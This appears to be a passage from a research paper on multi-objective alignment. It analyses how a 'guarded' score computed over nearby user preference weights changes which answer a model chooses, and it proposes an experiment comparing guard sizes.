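For the 80/20 user, the full explanation has a guarded score of 0.746 at δ = 0.02, compared with 0.718 for the one-line answer, so the choice doesn't change. At δ = 0.10, the full explanation scores 0.69 and the one-line answer scores 0.71, so the one-line answer is chosen instead. Guarding at δ = 0.02 therefore preserves most of the user's control, but at δ = 0.10 it starts to override the request.

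Guarding doesn't remove abrupt changes in content. With these two answers and δ = 0.02, it only moves the switch from w = 75% to w = 76.5%. The possible benefit is also small for an ideally trained model. On a 0–1 scale, the model's score falls by at most δ within the guarded range, and no other policy scores higher at w. Guarding can therefore raise the lowest score in the range by at most δ, which is 0.02 here.

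A guard also doesn't fix a model that writes a bad answer at one setting. If the only candidate at 74/26 is the muddled paragraph, scoring it under several nearby weights doesn't improve it. The system needs better candidates, which Mao and colleagues' neighbourhood sampling might supply. Ranking those candidates by the guarded score would need no further text generation.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Son and colleagues test a guard of this kind. Xu and colleagues' uncertainty sets are local, but they surround the training data. Neither ρ₀ nor τ translates into percentage points of preference weight. RMOD could become a local guard if it started from the user's weights and limited how far they could move. An experiment could compare limits of 0, 2 and 10 percentage points, measuring the lowest score near each request and the range of outcomes the user can still reach.
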